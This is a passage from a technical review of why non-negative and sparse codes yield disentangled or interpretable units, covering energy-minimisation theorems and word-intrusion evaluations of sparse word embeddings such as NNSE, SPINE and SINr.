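They can't test this conclusion with their own word vectors, because they removed most of the negative evidence beforehand. They scored each word-context pair by the logarithm of how often it occurs relative to chance, then set all negative scores to zero. A pair that occurs half as often as chance would predict scores −0.69, and setting that score to zero makes the pair indistinguishable from one that occurs exactly as often as chance would predict.

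Words that describe an absence, such as "bald" (lacking hair) and "vegan" (avoiding animal products), are a harder case. A signed code could give "bald" a negative value on a hair dimension. A non-negative code can still represent the word by giving it a positive value on a separate dimension, perhaps shared with "shaven" and "scalp", and "vegan" could join "kosher" and "gluten-free" on a dimension for diets. But if "lacks hair" counts as a positive fact, almost any absence can be renamed in the same way, and the claim that people store only positive facts has little content.

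The argument from economy is more plausible if it claims only that people need not store absences they would expect anyway. Nobody expects a dog to have wheels, but most people have hair and most diners eat cheese, so "bald" and "vegan" describe absences we would not expect. On this view, people asked to describe a vegan should mention early that vegans do not eat meat. The property lists that Murphy and colleagues cite concern concrete concepts, so they are weak evidence for or against this view.

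In embeddings learned from text, a hair dimension may well also give "bald" a high positive value, next to "hairy", because writers who use the word "bald" often mention hair nearby. Such a dimension would be readable as a topic, but it would not record who has hair. If "bald" scores zero instead, that zero looks the same as the zero for "Tuesday", to which hair is irrelevant. A signed code can distinguish lacking hair from having nothing to do with hair, and this kind of distinction matters most for concepts with two poles.

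## When non-negativity makes each unit follow a single factor

Non-negative matrix factorisation finds parts that many inputs lack, and it relies on the resulting zeros in the data. But some factors, such as the brightness of a photograph or the location of an animal, are never absent. In the earlier example, the signed L1 penalty led to the mixed axes when two factors were always active. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that a non-negative code can find the true axes even then, if it also uses as little energy as possible.

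Both conditions come from biology, since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate and firing uses energy. The energy of a code is the sum of its squared entries, averaged over all inputs. Whittington and colleagues call a code *disentangled* if each unit responds to at most one factor, though several units may respond to the same factor.

### What the theorems assume

Their first theorem has five premises.

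1. The factors e₁ to eₖ are statistically independent. Each has a mean of zero, the same variance σ² and the same range, from −a to a.
2. The code is linear, z = Me + c. The matrix M sets how much of each factor goes into each unit, and c gives each unit a constant offset.
3. No entry of z is ever negative.
4. The variances of the units add up to a fixed amount C. Without this premise the cheapest code would be zero everywhere.
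5. The code has the lowest energy of all codes that meet the other four conditions.

Every row of M therefore has at most one non-zero entry, so no unit mixes factors. However, the theorem does not guarantee that every factor gets a unit. One of the optimal codes puts all its variance into a single unit for a single factor and does not represent the other factors.

The second theorem closes this gap, and it no longer gives the network direct access to the factors. The network receives only mixtures, x = Ae, and its code must rebuild them exactly as x = Dz + b. Instead of fixing the variance, the theorem fixes the sum of the squared entries of the dictionary D. This prevents the code from shrinking while D grows to compensate, just as fixing the length of the directions does for L1. The theorem also requires the columns of A to be at right angles and equally long, which is roughly true when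 a few factors are mixed at random into a large number of observed values. Under these conditions, each unit in the optimal code follows at most one factor, and every factor has at least one unit that follows it.

### Why a mixed unit costs more

Suppose two independent factors are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. A unit that follows only one of them, e₁, needs an offset of 1 to stay non-negative. Its energy is its variance plus the square of its mean, or 1/3 + 1 = 1.33, so two such units have a total energy of 2.67.

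After a 45-degree rotation, the first unit follows (e₁ + e₂)/√2. Its variance is still 1/3, but it falls to −1.41 when both factors are at −1, so it needs an offset of 1.41. Its energy is 1/3 + 2 = 2.33, and the two rotated units have a total energy of 4.67, up from 2.67 before the rotation. The larger offsets account for the whole difference. Even a 10-degree rotation raises the total to 3.35.

The proof does the same sum for any number of units and factors. Because the factors are independent, they can all take their worst values at once, so unit j needs an offset of a Σₖ|Mⱼₖ|. The total energy is then

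(1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

The first term is the same for every code. The second adds a penalty for each pair of factors that share a unit, so it is zero only if no unit combines two factors. In the example, the first term is 2.67, and the rotation adds 2.

L1 now also favors the true axes. Each non-negative unit's average value equals its offset, so the expected L1 is 2.00 on the true axes and 2.83 after the rotation. For the signed code, the corresponding values were 1.00 and 0.94. When factors cancel in a rotated unit, its value is now 1.41, the middle of its range, instead of close to zero.

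In the optimal code for this example, each unit's activity is spread evenly between 0 and 2, so it is almost never exactly zero and the code is not sparse. A unit can therefore follow a single factor perfectly while being active on almost every input.

### An error in the proof

The published version of the second theorem omitted the premise that the code is linear. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error, and a corrected version of the paper adds the premise. The corrected version also requires the dictionary to have a fixed size, whereas the published version required only a finite one. If the size only has to be finite, there is no lowest-energy code, because shrinking the code further always reduces the energy.

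The original proof derived z from x, and so left out any part of z that the dictionary maps to zero. If there are more units than factors, the code can contain such a part, which can vary non-linearly with the factors and keep the units above zero with a smaller penalty than a constant offset does.

The correction includes a counterexample with four units and the same two factors. Let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. The first unit is max(u, 0), the second is max(−u, 0), and the other two are the same functions of v. Subtracting the second unit from the first recovers u exactly, with no offset. This code has an energy of 0.67, half that of the best linear code with a dictionary of the same size, and all four of its units mix both factors.

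Splitting e₁ and e₂ themselves in this way also gives an energy of 0.67, so minimizing energy no longer favors the true axes in this example once a code can split values at zero. An L1 penalty does even worse, because the two halves of u add up to |u| and the result is the same as for the signed code.

| Code for the two factors | Energy, true axes | Energy, axes turned 45 degrees | L1, true axes | L1, axes turned 45 degrees |
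|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Non-negative, linear with offsets | 2.67 | 4.67 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Non-negative, split at zero | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Many networks can easily make this split because they use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common non-linear function that passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. The case for non-negativity in non-linear networks therefore rests on experiments, as Whittington and colleagues acknowledge in the correction. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) later studied when an efficient non-linear code should split a single variable into two opposite halves. They found that it should split dense variables but not sparse ones, which would explain why neurons in the retina come in such pairs.

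### Training networks with and without each constraint

The simplest experiment used a linear network with one hidden layer of 188 units. Whittington and colleagues generated 200,000 examples from six independent factors, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The input was a random rotation of the six factors, and the target was a random linear mixture of them. The training objective combined the prediction error with penalties on negative activity, squared activity and squared weights. The weight penalty keeps the network from shrinking its activity just by enlarging its weights, as fixing the size of the dictionary elements does in sparse coding.

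To measure mixing, they estimated how much information each active unit carried about each factor, then calculated the share that concerned the factor it carried the most information about. With all the constraints in place, the hidden layer divided into separate groups of units, one for each factor. Units mixed the factors when there were no constraints and, in averages over five random starts, when any one constraint was removed.

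Given the same kind of data, a ReLU network with five hidden layers separated the factors in every layer. When the researchers cubed each input first, the early layers mixed the factors and only the later layers separated them. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the early layers have to undo the cubing and so cannot be linear in the factors, whereas the output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, as in the theorem.

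They then removed the targets and trained autoencoders, networks that rebuild their own input. These had a ten-unit code and received 50 observed values mixed from six factors. Again, only the versions with every constraint put the factors in separate units. The same happened with deep autoencoders trained on data that had first passed through a random non-linear network. The theorem covers neither experiment, so the constraints can work beyond the linear case, although the counterexample shows that they don't always work there.

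Shapes3D is a standard benchmark of artificial images that vary in six known factors. Whittington and colleagues tested it with a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to its code and penalises codes that stray from a standard bell curve. That penalty already limits energy, so they added only non-negativity and the penalty on weights. The model separated the factors better as the weight penalty grew, and it generally did so better than any of the β-VAEs they trained, a common baseline that strengthens the bell-curve penalty. Adding a ReLU to the β-VAE also improved its scores, and this comparison isolates the effect of non-negativity better than the first.

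A different method has worked better, though. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included two of the same researchers, compared models using a score on which 1 means that each unit carries information about only one factor. On Shapes3D, an autoencoder with the biological constraints scored 0.56, while a model with strong weight penalties, whose units could take only a few fixed values, scored 0.99.

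### Sparsity without non-negativity

A ReLU makes activity sparse as well as non-negative, so either property might explain these results. To find out which, Whittington and colleagues tried sparsity penalties of various strengths on the task with six factors and the shallow network. None separated the factors, and neither did a sparsity penalty on the weights. They concluded that ReLUs help here by enforcing non-negativity.

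This agrees with the earlier calculation for the signed code, since these factors were also evenly spread and always active. Another experiment in the same paper used sparser data, in which exactly one of six categories was present at a time. Here a sparsity penalty separated the categories, and so did non-negativity combined with the energy and weight penalties.

For categories, non-negativity works for a simpler geometric reason. Each category has its own pattern of activity, and reading out the patterns takes the least energy when they are at right angles. Two patterns without negative entries can be at right angles only if no unit is active in both. Whittington and colleagues used this to prove a third theorem, that when categories are equally common, each unit of the code that uses the least energy responds to at most one category.

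Together, these experiments are the clearest evidence that the two constraints work differently. Sparsity requires factors that are often absent. Non-negativity with low energy also worked for factors that were always present, though in linear codes it works only if the offset is the lowest-energy way to keep activations non-negative.

### Correlated factors can still separate

Statistical independence is a strong assumption, since most properties of real things are correlated. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that a much weaker condition is enough for linear codes. The proof uses independence mainly to ensure that the factors can reach their worst values together, which forces a mixed unit to have a large offset. The factors therefore need only what Dorrell and colleagues call *range independence*,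 which means that the range of one factor stays the same when another is fixed at either of its extremes. They proved that the optimal code then separates the factors.

Suppose that e₁ and e₂ still range from −1 to 1 but are never extreme together, so that the data evenly fill the diamond where |e₁| + |e₂| is at most 1. The two factors are uncorrelated. A unit that follows e₁ alone still needs an offset of 1, but one that follows (e₁ + e₂)/√2 needs only 0.71. The total energy is 2.33 on the true axes and 1.33 after a 45-degree rotation, so the lowest-energy code mixes the factors. The diamond is a square turned by 45 degrees, and the code aligns with its sides, which may not correspond to anything a person would call a factor.

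Range independence is sufficient but not necessary. The exact condition is that, for every choice of weights w,

(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ cov(sⱼ, sₖ) > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

Here s holds the mean-centered factors, with each factor's sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The first term is the squared offset of a mixed unit, the second accounts for correlations, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared offsets of the pure units that could replace it. If the inequality fails for even one w, some mixing saves energy. For the diamond, with both weights at 1/√2, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1.

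Because the condition depends on minimum values, a few extreme inputs can determine whether each unit follows a single factor. Dorrell and colleagues built a data set in which deleting one point changed the best code from separate to mixed. Across many generated data sets, their condition correctly predicted which codes would mix, but a measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not.

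They also tested the idea in a non-linear network. The input was a 9-by-9 grid with one lit pixel, and the network had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. With the constraints, each of the 25 hidden units responded to either region or position, while without them each unit responded to both. The researchers then removed some combinations of region and position from the training data. Removing a single extreme combination did not produce mixed units, but removing more from the same corner did. Removing combinations along the diagonals, including one in each corner, caused no mixing. Correlating the two factors while keeping every combination caused less mixing than removing combinations from a corner, even when both changes made the factors equally informative about each other.

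Two experiments on neurons that track an animal's location seem to fit the same pattern. In both, reward was correlated with position. Butler and colleagues (2019) alternated between fixed reward locations and periods when rewards appeared at random places, so every combination of position and reward could occur. They found that the neurons kept a purely spatial code. Boccara and colleagues (2019) kept the possible reward locations fixed for a whole day, which ruled out many combinations, and reported that the neurons' firing patterns warped towards the rewards.

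Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the contrast with linear recurrent networks, which update their activity step by step, as they moved through simulated rooms. The networks kept separate units for position and for the distance and direction to the reward as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, and developed mixed units only when every room had fixed rewards. The simulation supports the explanation, but it came after the two experiments, which also differed in other ways. A new experiment that varied only the missing combinations would be a stronger test.

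*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that a related condition applies to the sparse dictionaries used on language models.

### Where the guarantees stop

Both theorems about independent factors describe the optimal code, which training may not find. The general guarantee is also weaker for L1 than for energy. Dorrell and colleagues proved that separating factors lowers the activity penalty for norms above L1, but for L1 itself they proved only that separation does not increase it. For example, replacing the mixed unit (e₁ + e₂)/√2 + 1.41 with two pure units, each carrying its share of one factor, cuts the energy from 2.33 to 1.33 but leaves the L1 at 1.41. The true axes in the table have a lower L1 because they concentrate each factor in a single unit.

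The second theorem also requires at least as many units as factors, and at least as many observed values as units. Superposition violates this requirement, and widening the code does not help, because the activations still have too few dimensions for the features' directions to be at right angles. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington extended the exact condition to directions that overlap. In their version, the penalty on weights pushes the code toward overlapping patterns for overlapping factors, which can mix factors that would otherwise separate and occasionally separates factors that would otherwise mix. Their result still assumes more observed values than factors, so it does not cover superposition either.

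Exact reconstruction is another strong assumption. If a code has to rebuild every input perfectly, a combination that occurs once in a million inputs counts as much towards the offset as a common one. Real training tolerates some error. Dorrell and colleagues used four inputs at the corners of a square and gave one of them a probability of 1 percent. The code separated the two factors when errors were penalized heavily, but it ignored the rare corner and mixed them when the penalty was smaller. A code could also mix two properties of text that can occur together but almost never do.

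All these tests also used factors the experimenters knew in advance. If the list of factors is incomplete, a unit that follows one factor can seem to follow several. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but range-independent, and each of its units followed one object. When they analysed the units as if only two objects existed, the units for the third seemed to respond to both the others. Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind word meanings, so a test of word embeddings needs another way to decide whether a dimension stands for one thing.

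## Semantic coherence: what people saw in sparse word embeddings

When there is no list of true factors to compare against, researchers usually ask people to judge the words with the highest values on a dimension. A dimension is *semantically coherent* if those words share a meaning that people recognise. The *word intrusion test* checks this by adding a word that doesn't belong and asking people to find it, so their answers can be scored as right or wrong.

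Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced the test in 2009 to evaluate topic models, which summarise a collection of documents as lists of related words. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell brought it to word embeddings in their 2012 study. One of their puzzles was:

bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet

The intruder is "quickly". To make such a puzzle, the researcher picks a dimension, sorts the vocabulary by value on that dimension and takes the top five words. The intruder comes from the bottom half of the list but must be in the top 10 percent on some other dimension, which excludes words that score low everywhere. The researcher then shuffles the six words. If the top words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and will be right 1 time in 6. Many later studies used four top words, which raises the chance of guessing right to 1 in 5.

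This puzzle is fairly easy because "quickly" is the only adverb among five nouns. People could spot it without noticing that the others are all parts of a house or things in one. A dimension of unrelated nouns would pass too, so a high score can reflect shared grammar as well as shared meaning.

### Non-negative sparse embedding

Murphy and colleagues called their method *non-negative sparse embedding* (NNSE). It is close to Hoyer's non-negative sparse coding, but lets the dictionary contain negative numbers. Summed over all words, it minimises

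‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ, with every zᵢ ≥ 0 and every direction no longer than 1

Here x is the word's row of context scores. The scores came from a web corpus of about 16 billion words and covered both the documents in which a word appeared and its grammatical relations to other words.

Three raters solved each puzzle. They found the intruder 92.33 percent of the time for NNSE and 46.33 percent for an SVD with 300 dimensions. If raters answer correctly whenever they see the theme and guess otherwise, they saw a theme in about 91 percent of the NNSE puzzles and 36 percent of the SVD puzzles. The SVD score fits the earlier observation that the SVD rule sometimes produces readable axes, though much less often than NNSE.

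The NNSE code used about 51 of its 1,000 dimensions per word, so it was about 95 percent zeros. The paper's table lists 99.95 percent, which must be a mistake, because that would leave each word with half an active dimension on average.

The best NNSE and SVD models did about equally well on behavioural and brain-imaging data. The readable dimensions therefore did not reduce peak accuracy, although NNSE needed more dimensions to reach it.

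### Sparse codes for ready-made vectors

By 2015, many researchers were using dense word vectors that others had already trained. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) converted four published sets of these vectors into sparse codes. The four included GloVe, which is learned from counts of how often words occur together, and a set trained with Skip-Gram, one of the two word2vec methods. The new vectors were 10 or 20 times as long as the old ones, and an L1 penalty made more than 90 percent of their entries zero.

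Faruqui and colleagues describe a signed code and a non-negative one. They used the non-negative code only as a step towards vectors of zeros and ones, and gave their judges puzzles from the signed code. Their experiment therefore comes close to testing sparsity without non-negativity.

They took the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each of the four sets, before and after the conversion. This gave 100 puzzles for the dense vectors and 100 for the sparse ones, each with four top words and an intruder. Three judges answered every puzzle. Average accuracy rose from 57 to 71 percent, and all three judges did better on the sparse vectors. The paper's text mistakenly describes the accuracy figures as agreement between judges, which rose from 70 to 77 percent.

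With 100 puzzles on each side, a 14-point gap is about twice its standard error if the three judges count as a single opinion. The selection of dimensions is a bigger worry. The judges saw only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance, which is half of a dense set with 50 dimensions but less than 1 percent of the 3,000 in the sparse code for GloVe. Those dimensions may be easier or harder to interpret than the rest.

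In *Sparse Word Embeddings Using ℓ1 Regularized Online Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016) trained CBOW, one of the two word2vec methods, with an L1 penalty. They reported that the resulting embeddings were more interpretable than the dense originals, with fewer than 10 percent of their entries non-zero.

### SPINE

In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2018) used an early sparse autoencoder for words. This neural network converted a GloVe or word2vec vector of 300 numbers into a code of 1,000 numbers. They trained it on 15,000 common English words.

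Each unit of the code uses a *capped ReLU*, a ReLU that also lowers any value above 1 to 1. The code is therefore non-negative, and a value of 1 always means that a unit is fully on.

The training objective adds up three losses.

1. The *reconstruction loss* is the usual squared error. During training, the researchers added random noise to the inputs, which made the codes 6 percent sparser for a similar reconstruction loss.
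2. The *average sparsity loss* limits how much each unit is used across the vocabulary. If a unit's average activation is ρ, the loss is (ρ − 0.15)² when ρ is above 0.15, and zero otherwise.
3. The *partial sparsity loss* is z(1 − z) for each entry z of the code, summed over the units and averaged over the words. It is zero when z is 0 or 1, and largest, at 0.25, when z is 0.5.

The last loss, the partial sparsity loss, pushes each unit to be either fully on or off for a given word. The average sparsity loss can't distinguish a unit that is fully on for 15 percent of the words and off for the rest from one that has the value 0.15 for every word, and is zero for both. The partial sparsity loss is zero for the first unit and about 0.13 per word for the second. Adding it made the codes 22 percent sparser for GloVe and 67 percent sparser for word2vec, at a comparable reconstruction loss.

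For the human test, Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 dimensions at random from the 1,000 in each sparse code, and used all 300 from the dense vectors. Each puzzle had four top words and an intruder, and went to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. The researchers used the majority answer, or picked one of the three at random if all the workers disagreed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its middle column shows the results for a version of the method from Faruqui and colleagues.

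| Starting vectors | Dense original | L1 sparse coding | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97 | 28.18 | 68.35 |
| word2vec | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |

For the word "remote", the strongest SPINE dimensions built from word2vec included one that grouped "villages", "hamlet" and "huts" and another that grouped "button", "click" and "keyboard". Two senses of the word thus had separate dimensions.

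Majority voting makes these scores hard to compare with averages over judges. If each worker is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, and mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong words, the vote is right 72 percent of the time. Voting doesn't improve random guesses, so it also widens the gap between readable and unreadable vectors.

Agreement among the workers is a poor guide to coherence. If three people choose at random among five words, at least two agree 52 percent of the time, and all three agree 4 percent of the time. For the dense GloVe vectors, the figures were 76 and 22 percent, but the majority answer was right barely more often than chance, so the workers must often have agreed on the wrong word. One of the top words may itself have been the odd one out, or hurried workers may have shared a habit such as choosing the first word.

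Results on seven practical tasks were more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. The tasks included classifying questions and news posts, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and matching people's ratings of word similarity. SPINE beat dense GloVe on six of the seven, but beat dense word2vec on only three. L1 sparse coding beat SPINE on three tasks with GloVe and on five with word2vec. On word similarity, SPINE scored lower than the dense vectors in both cases, by 2 points for GloVe and nearly 6 for word2vec.

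### Which constraint made the difference?

Subramanian and colleagues write that their results strengthen the hypothesis that non-negativity and sparsity lead to coherent dimensions. But SPINE differs from GloVe in both sparsity and non-negativity, as NNSE does from SVD, so neither comparison can separate the effects of the two constraints. The methods in each comparison also differ in other ways.

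The middle column of the SPINE results is especially hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. L1 sparse coding scored only 5 points higher than dense GloVe, which is within the margin of error for 300 puzzles. For word2vec, the gain of 16 points is too large to be noise, but only a third of SPINE's gain. How we should interpret this depends on whether the sparse code allowed negative values.

Subramanian and colleagues describe the method as non-negative and print the non-negative objective, but they don't state which version they ran. The printed objective doesn't tell us, because it also requires the dictionary to be non-negative, and such a model couldn't reproduce the negative numbers in a GloVe vector. Faruqui and colleagues print the same formula but explain that they constrained only the code. If the version Subramanian and colleagues ran was signed, the result suggests that sparsity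 alone is not enough, and non-negativity may matter. If it was non-negative, both constraints together did almost nothing for GloVe, and much of SPINE's success must come from something else.

Tuning also favoured SPINE in the human test. Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings with an automatic coherence score, borrowed from topic modelling, that tends to agree with human judgements and is very close to what the test measured. The most coherent settings rebuilt the vectors badly, so they capped the reconstruction loss and picked the most coherent model below the cap. For L1 sparse coding they used the recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for performance on a word similarity task. They also shortened its codes to 1,000 dimensions to match SPINE, although the recommended length for both GloVe and Skip-Gram vectors was 3,000.

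An experiment in the SPINE paper suggests that the kind of sparsity matters too. Replacing the autoencoder's two sparsity losses with an L1 penalty lowered the automatic coherence score at a given reconstruction loss. The paper points out that the L1 penalty doesn't depend on how the zeros are distributed. With two dimensions, the penalty is the same whether one dimension is zero for every word or each is zero for half of them, but both dimensions distinguish some words from others only in the second case. People did not judge the L1 version, so this is weaker evidence than the main test.

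Luo, Liu and colleagues (2015) came closest to testing non-negativity alone, in *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings*. They trained Skip-Gram vectors without a sparsity penalty but kept every entry at zero or above. Training adjusts the vectors in many small steps, and their simple version set an entry to zero whenever a step would have made it negative. If this happens to many entries at once, the vector ends up far from where the step was meant to take it. Their improved version therefore shrank the step until fewer than 1 in 60 entries would turn negative, or until the step reached a minimum size.

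Each puzzle contained five top words and an intruder. People found the intruder in 32.62 percent of the puzzles for ordinary Skip-Gram, 61.40 percent for the simple version and 94.80 percent for the improved version. The last figure is slightly above the 92 percent that Luo and colleagues list for NNSE. A method can therefore score very highly without an explicit sparsity penalty.

This does not show that sparsity is unnecessary, because the vectors may well have been sparse. Luo and colleagues do not report how many entries were zero, but the training objective favours sparsity when vectors are non-negative. Skip-Gram raises the dot product of the vectors of words that occur together and lowers it for random pairs. Signed vectors can have a negative dot product, but for non-negative vectors the minimum is zero, which they reach only if the two words have no active dimension in common. Most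 random pairs are unrelated, so training pushes non-negative vectors towards having few active dimensions.

Their models also differed from ordinary Skip-Gram in ways other than sign. They used a single vector for each word instead of separate word and context vectors, and a different learning rate for each word. The step-size rule, which has nothing to do with meaning, added 33 points, more than the 29-point difference between ordinary Skip-Gram and the simple version. Evidently, how well an algorithm satisfies a constraint during training can matter as much as the constraint itself.

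| Comparison | Gain in points | Sparsity penalty added | Non-negativity added | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD to NNSE | 46 | Yes | Yes | Directions no longer at right angles |
| Four dense sets to signed sparse codes | 14 | Yes | No | 10 to 20 times as many dimensions |
| GloVe to SPINE | 45 | Yes | Yes | 1,000 dimensions instead of 300, tuning for coherence |
| word2vec to SPINE | 49 | Yes | Yes | The same as for GloVe |
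| Skip-Gram to simple non-negative version | 29 | No | Yes | One vector per word, different learning rates |
| Skip-Gram to improved non-negative version | 62 | No | Yes | The same, plus the step-size rule |

The studies used different raters, vocabularies, scoring rules and ways of choosing dimensions, and their dense baselines alone ranged from 23 to 57 percent. So we can't subtract the rows of the table to credit sparsity with 14 points and non-negativity with the rest. None of these studies trained the same model with neither constraint, with each one alone and with both, and then gave all four versions to the same raters. That experiment would be easy to run by current standards, and it would separate the two effects much better than any comparison in the table.

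Even so, both studies that added one constraint reported more readable dimensions, and the largest gains came from models with non-negative codes. This fits the theory in the earlier sections that signed codes can rely on cancellation, which non-negativity rules out. The larger gains could also have arisen because the researchers who imposed non-negativity happened to tune or train their models better.

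### Below the top words

Every score so far covers only the top four or five words of a dimension. An average NNSE dimension was active for roughly 2,000 of the 40,000 words, but the raters saw only five of them. A dimension whose top five words all named rooms of a house would get a perfect score even if the rest of its words had nothing to do with houses.

The test also leaves out the words at the bottom of the ranking. In a non-negative sparse code these words all have a value of zero, but in a signed dimension they can form a second group with strongly negative values. Subramanian and colleagues rank words by absolute value in their printed examples of dense dimensions, which creates a different problem. This ranking can merge the two ends of a dimension into one list, which may look less coherent than either end alone. Their intrusion test avoided this problem by ranking words by signed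 value.

In *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings*, Balogh, Berend and colleagues looked further down each dimension's list of top words by replacing the raters with ConceptNet, a large database of common-sense facts that link words, such as "a lemon is sour". They used an L1 penalty to convert GloVe vectors into non-negative codes with 1,000 dimensions. For each dimension, they took the ten words with the highest values and ten random words with a value of zero, and measured how many ConceptNet links separated the words within each group.

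The top words were closer together than the zero words in 657 dimensions and further apart in 300. In the rest, the two were tied or the computer ran out of memory. One good dimension contained maize, crops, wheat, grain and soybean, with an average distance of 1.87 links, compared with 3.96 for its zero words. In another dimension, the top words were further apart than random words: contiguity, plume, maghreb, tchaikovsky, acuminate, maglev, trnava, interminably, snowboarder and convalesce.

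A meaningless dimension should fall on either side about equally often. If so, the split of 657 to 300 is what one would expect if about 37 percent of the dimensions were coherent and the rest were noise. This crude estimate bears on the question of which sparse code Subramanian and colleagues tested. Balogh and colleagues used nearly the same recipe as the non-negative version of that method, with the same starting vectors and number of dimensions. But the code in the SPINE comparison scored 28 percent, when guessing gives 20, which would suggest that far fewer than 37 percent of its dimensions were coherent. Perhaps that code was signed after all, or perhaps its settings worked poorly with 1,000 dimensions.

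Balogh and colleagues also varied sparsity while keeping the code non-negative, which none of the human studies did. Reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the average number of active dimensions per word from 52.9 to 186.9. They matched each dimension to a concept in ConceptNet, then measured how many of the dimension's top 50 words are linked to that concept and how many of the concept's words are active on the dimension. In the sparser code, more of the top words were linked to the concept, but fewer of the concept's words were active. The intrusion test detects only the first effect, so it will tend to favour sparser codes.

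Overall, the match with ConceptNet was poor. The sparser code scored 0.105 out of 1 on the two measures combined, partly because ConceptNet lacks many true links. Some automatic labels were also wrong in ways a person would notice. The method labelled one dimension "greek mythology" although its top words were porgy, tchaikovsky, bluebeard, falstaff and ariadne, which have much more to do with opera.

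Coherence can also improve while the vectors become less useful. When Subramanian and colleagues gave SPINE 2,000 or more dimensions, its coherence rose but its performance on practical tasks fell severely. With 500 dimensions, coherence fell. They consider an embedding with one dimension for every word highly interpretable but poor for practical tasks. Such an embedding would score near chance on the intrusion test, which requires several related words per dimension. Each dimension would have only one active word, so its other "top" words would be arbitrary.

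### Most of the French vocabulary

Common words have better vectors because they appear in more contexts in the training text, and raters are more likely to know them. SPINE's evaluation covered about 15,000 frequent words. In *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in French with a vocabulary of 323,000 words, including every word that occurred at least ten times in a 330-million-word news corpus. They removed most proper names from the puzzles.

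They compared SPINE with their own method, SINr, which uses no neural network. SINr builds a graph of words in which each link is weighted by the number of times two words occur together. An algorithm then divides the graph into communities of closely connected words. Each community becomes a dimension, and a word's value on it reflects how strongly the word is connected to that community. The vectors are sparse and non-negative without any penalty, because most words have no link to most communities and co-occurrence counts are never negative. One version had 22,807 dimensions and the other 4,708.

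The raters were 19 master's students in language technology. They saw three top words and an intruder, and could mark a word as the certain intruder, mark it as a probable one, or just rule out the words that seemed to belong.

| Outcome | SPINE | SINr, 22,807 dimensions | SINr, 4,708 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and right | 36% | 31% | 35% |
| Hesitated, with the intruder among the candidates | 20% | 22% | 25% |
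| Found all four words consistent | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Certain and wrong | 14% | 18% | 12% |
| Hesitated between two wrong words | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Saw no consistency at all | 19% | 14% | 15% |

The 36 percent for SPINE is about half of the 75 percent that Subramanian and colleagues had reported for English, but the two figures measure different things. The English workers had to choose a word, so lucky guesses raised their scores, whereas the French students did not have to choose when they were unsure. When the students were certain, they were right 72 percent of the time for SPINE, well above the 25 percent that guessing would give. Many dimensions were clearly readable, but many others were not, and in almost a fifth of the SPINE puzzles the students saw no connection between any of the words.

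Prouteau and colleagues mainly blame the large vocabulary. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of vocabulary size. They kept SPINE's original settings, including its 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary about twenty times as large, so each dimension had to cover many more words. They also trained the starting vectors on a corpus roughly three hundred times smaller than the one used for the English word2vec vectors. A fairer test would have tuned SPINE again, or at least asked the same students only about frequent words. Because the study had no dense baseline, it can't show how much the constraints helped in French.

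SINr did about as well as SPINE and ran about 17 times faster. The two methods share little except sparse, non-negative codes built from co-occurrence patterns, so this result is some evidence that SPINE's particular losses are not essential. But SINr also groups words directly by how often they appear together, which would tend to produce readable lists even if some of its values were negative.

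### Readable dimensions and readable words

SPINE's sparsity target allows an average of up to 150 fully active dimensions per word, which is a lot to read even if each dimension is clear. Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023), in *Sparser is better*, therefore distinguish a readable dimension from a readable vector. They suggest aiming for about ten active dimensions per word, based on studies of memory and the same sort of property lists that Murphy and colleagues cited.

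To see what such short descriptions would lose, they trained word2vec, SPINE and SINr on two English corpora. They then kept only the strongest entries in each word's vector (for word2vec, those with the largest absolute values) and set the rest to zero. They measured how well the similarities between vectors matched existing human similarity ratings, and collected no new ratings for this experiment.

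All three models kept roughly their original performance down to about 50 active dimensions, and SINr improved a little. At ten dimensions, performance fell, most of all for word2vec, but the vectors still held a good part of the information about similarity. Word2vec's resilience surprised the researchers. Its dimensions had been close to unreadable in the human tests, so a model can keep its performance with fewer active dimensions even if those dimensions are hard to read.

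Guillot and colleagues then replaced every remaining non-zero value with 1. SPINE and SINr lost some performance, while word2vec's collapsed. The researchers expected this of a dense model, but part of the drop has a simpler cause, the loss of signs. Unlike the non-negative SPINE and SINr codes, word2vec has negative values, so replacing both 0.8 and −0.8 with 1 makes two words at opposite ends of a dimension identical on it.

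## Object dimensions learned from human similarity judgements

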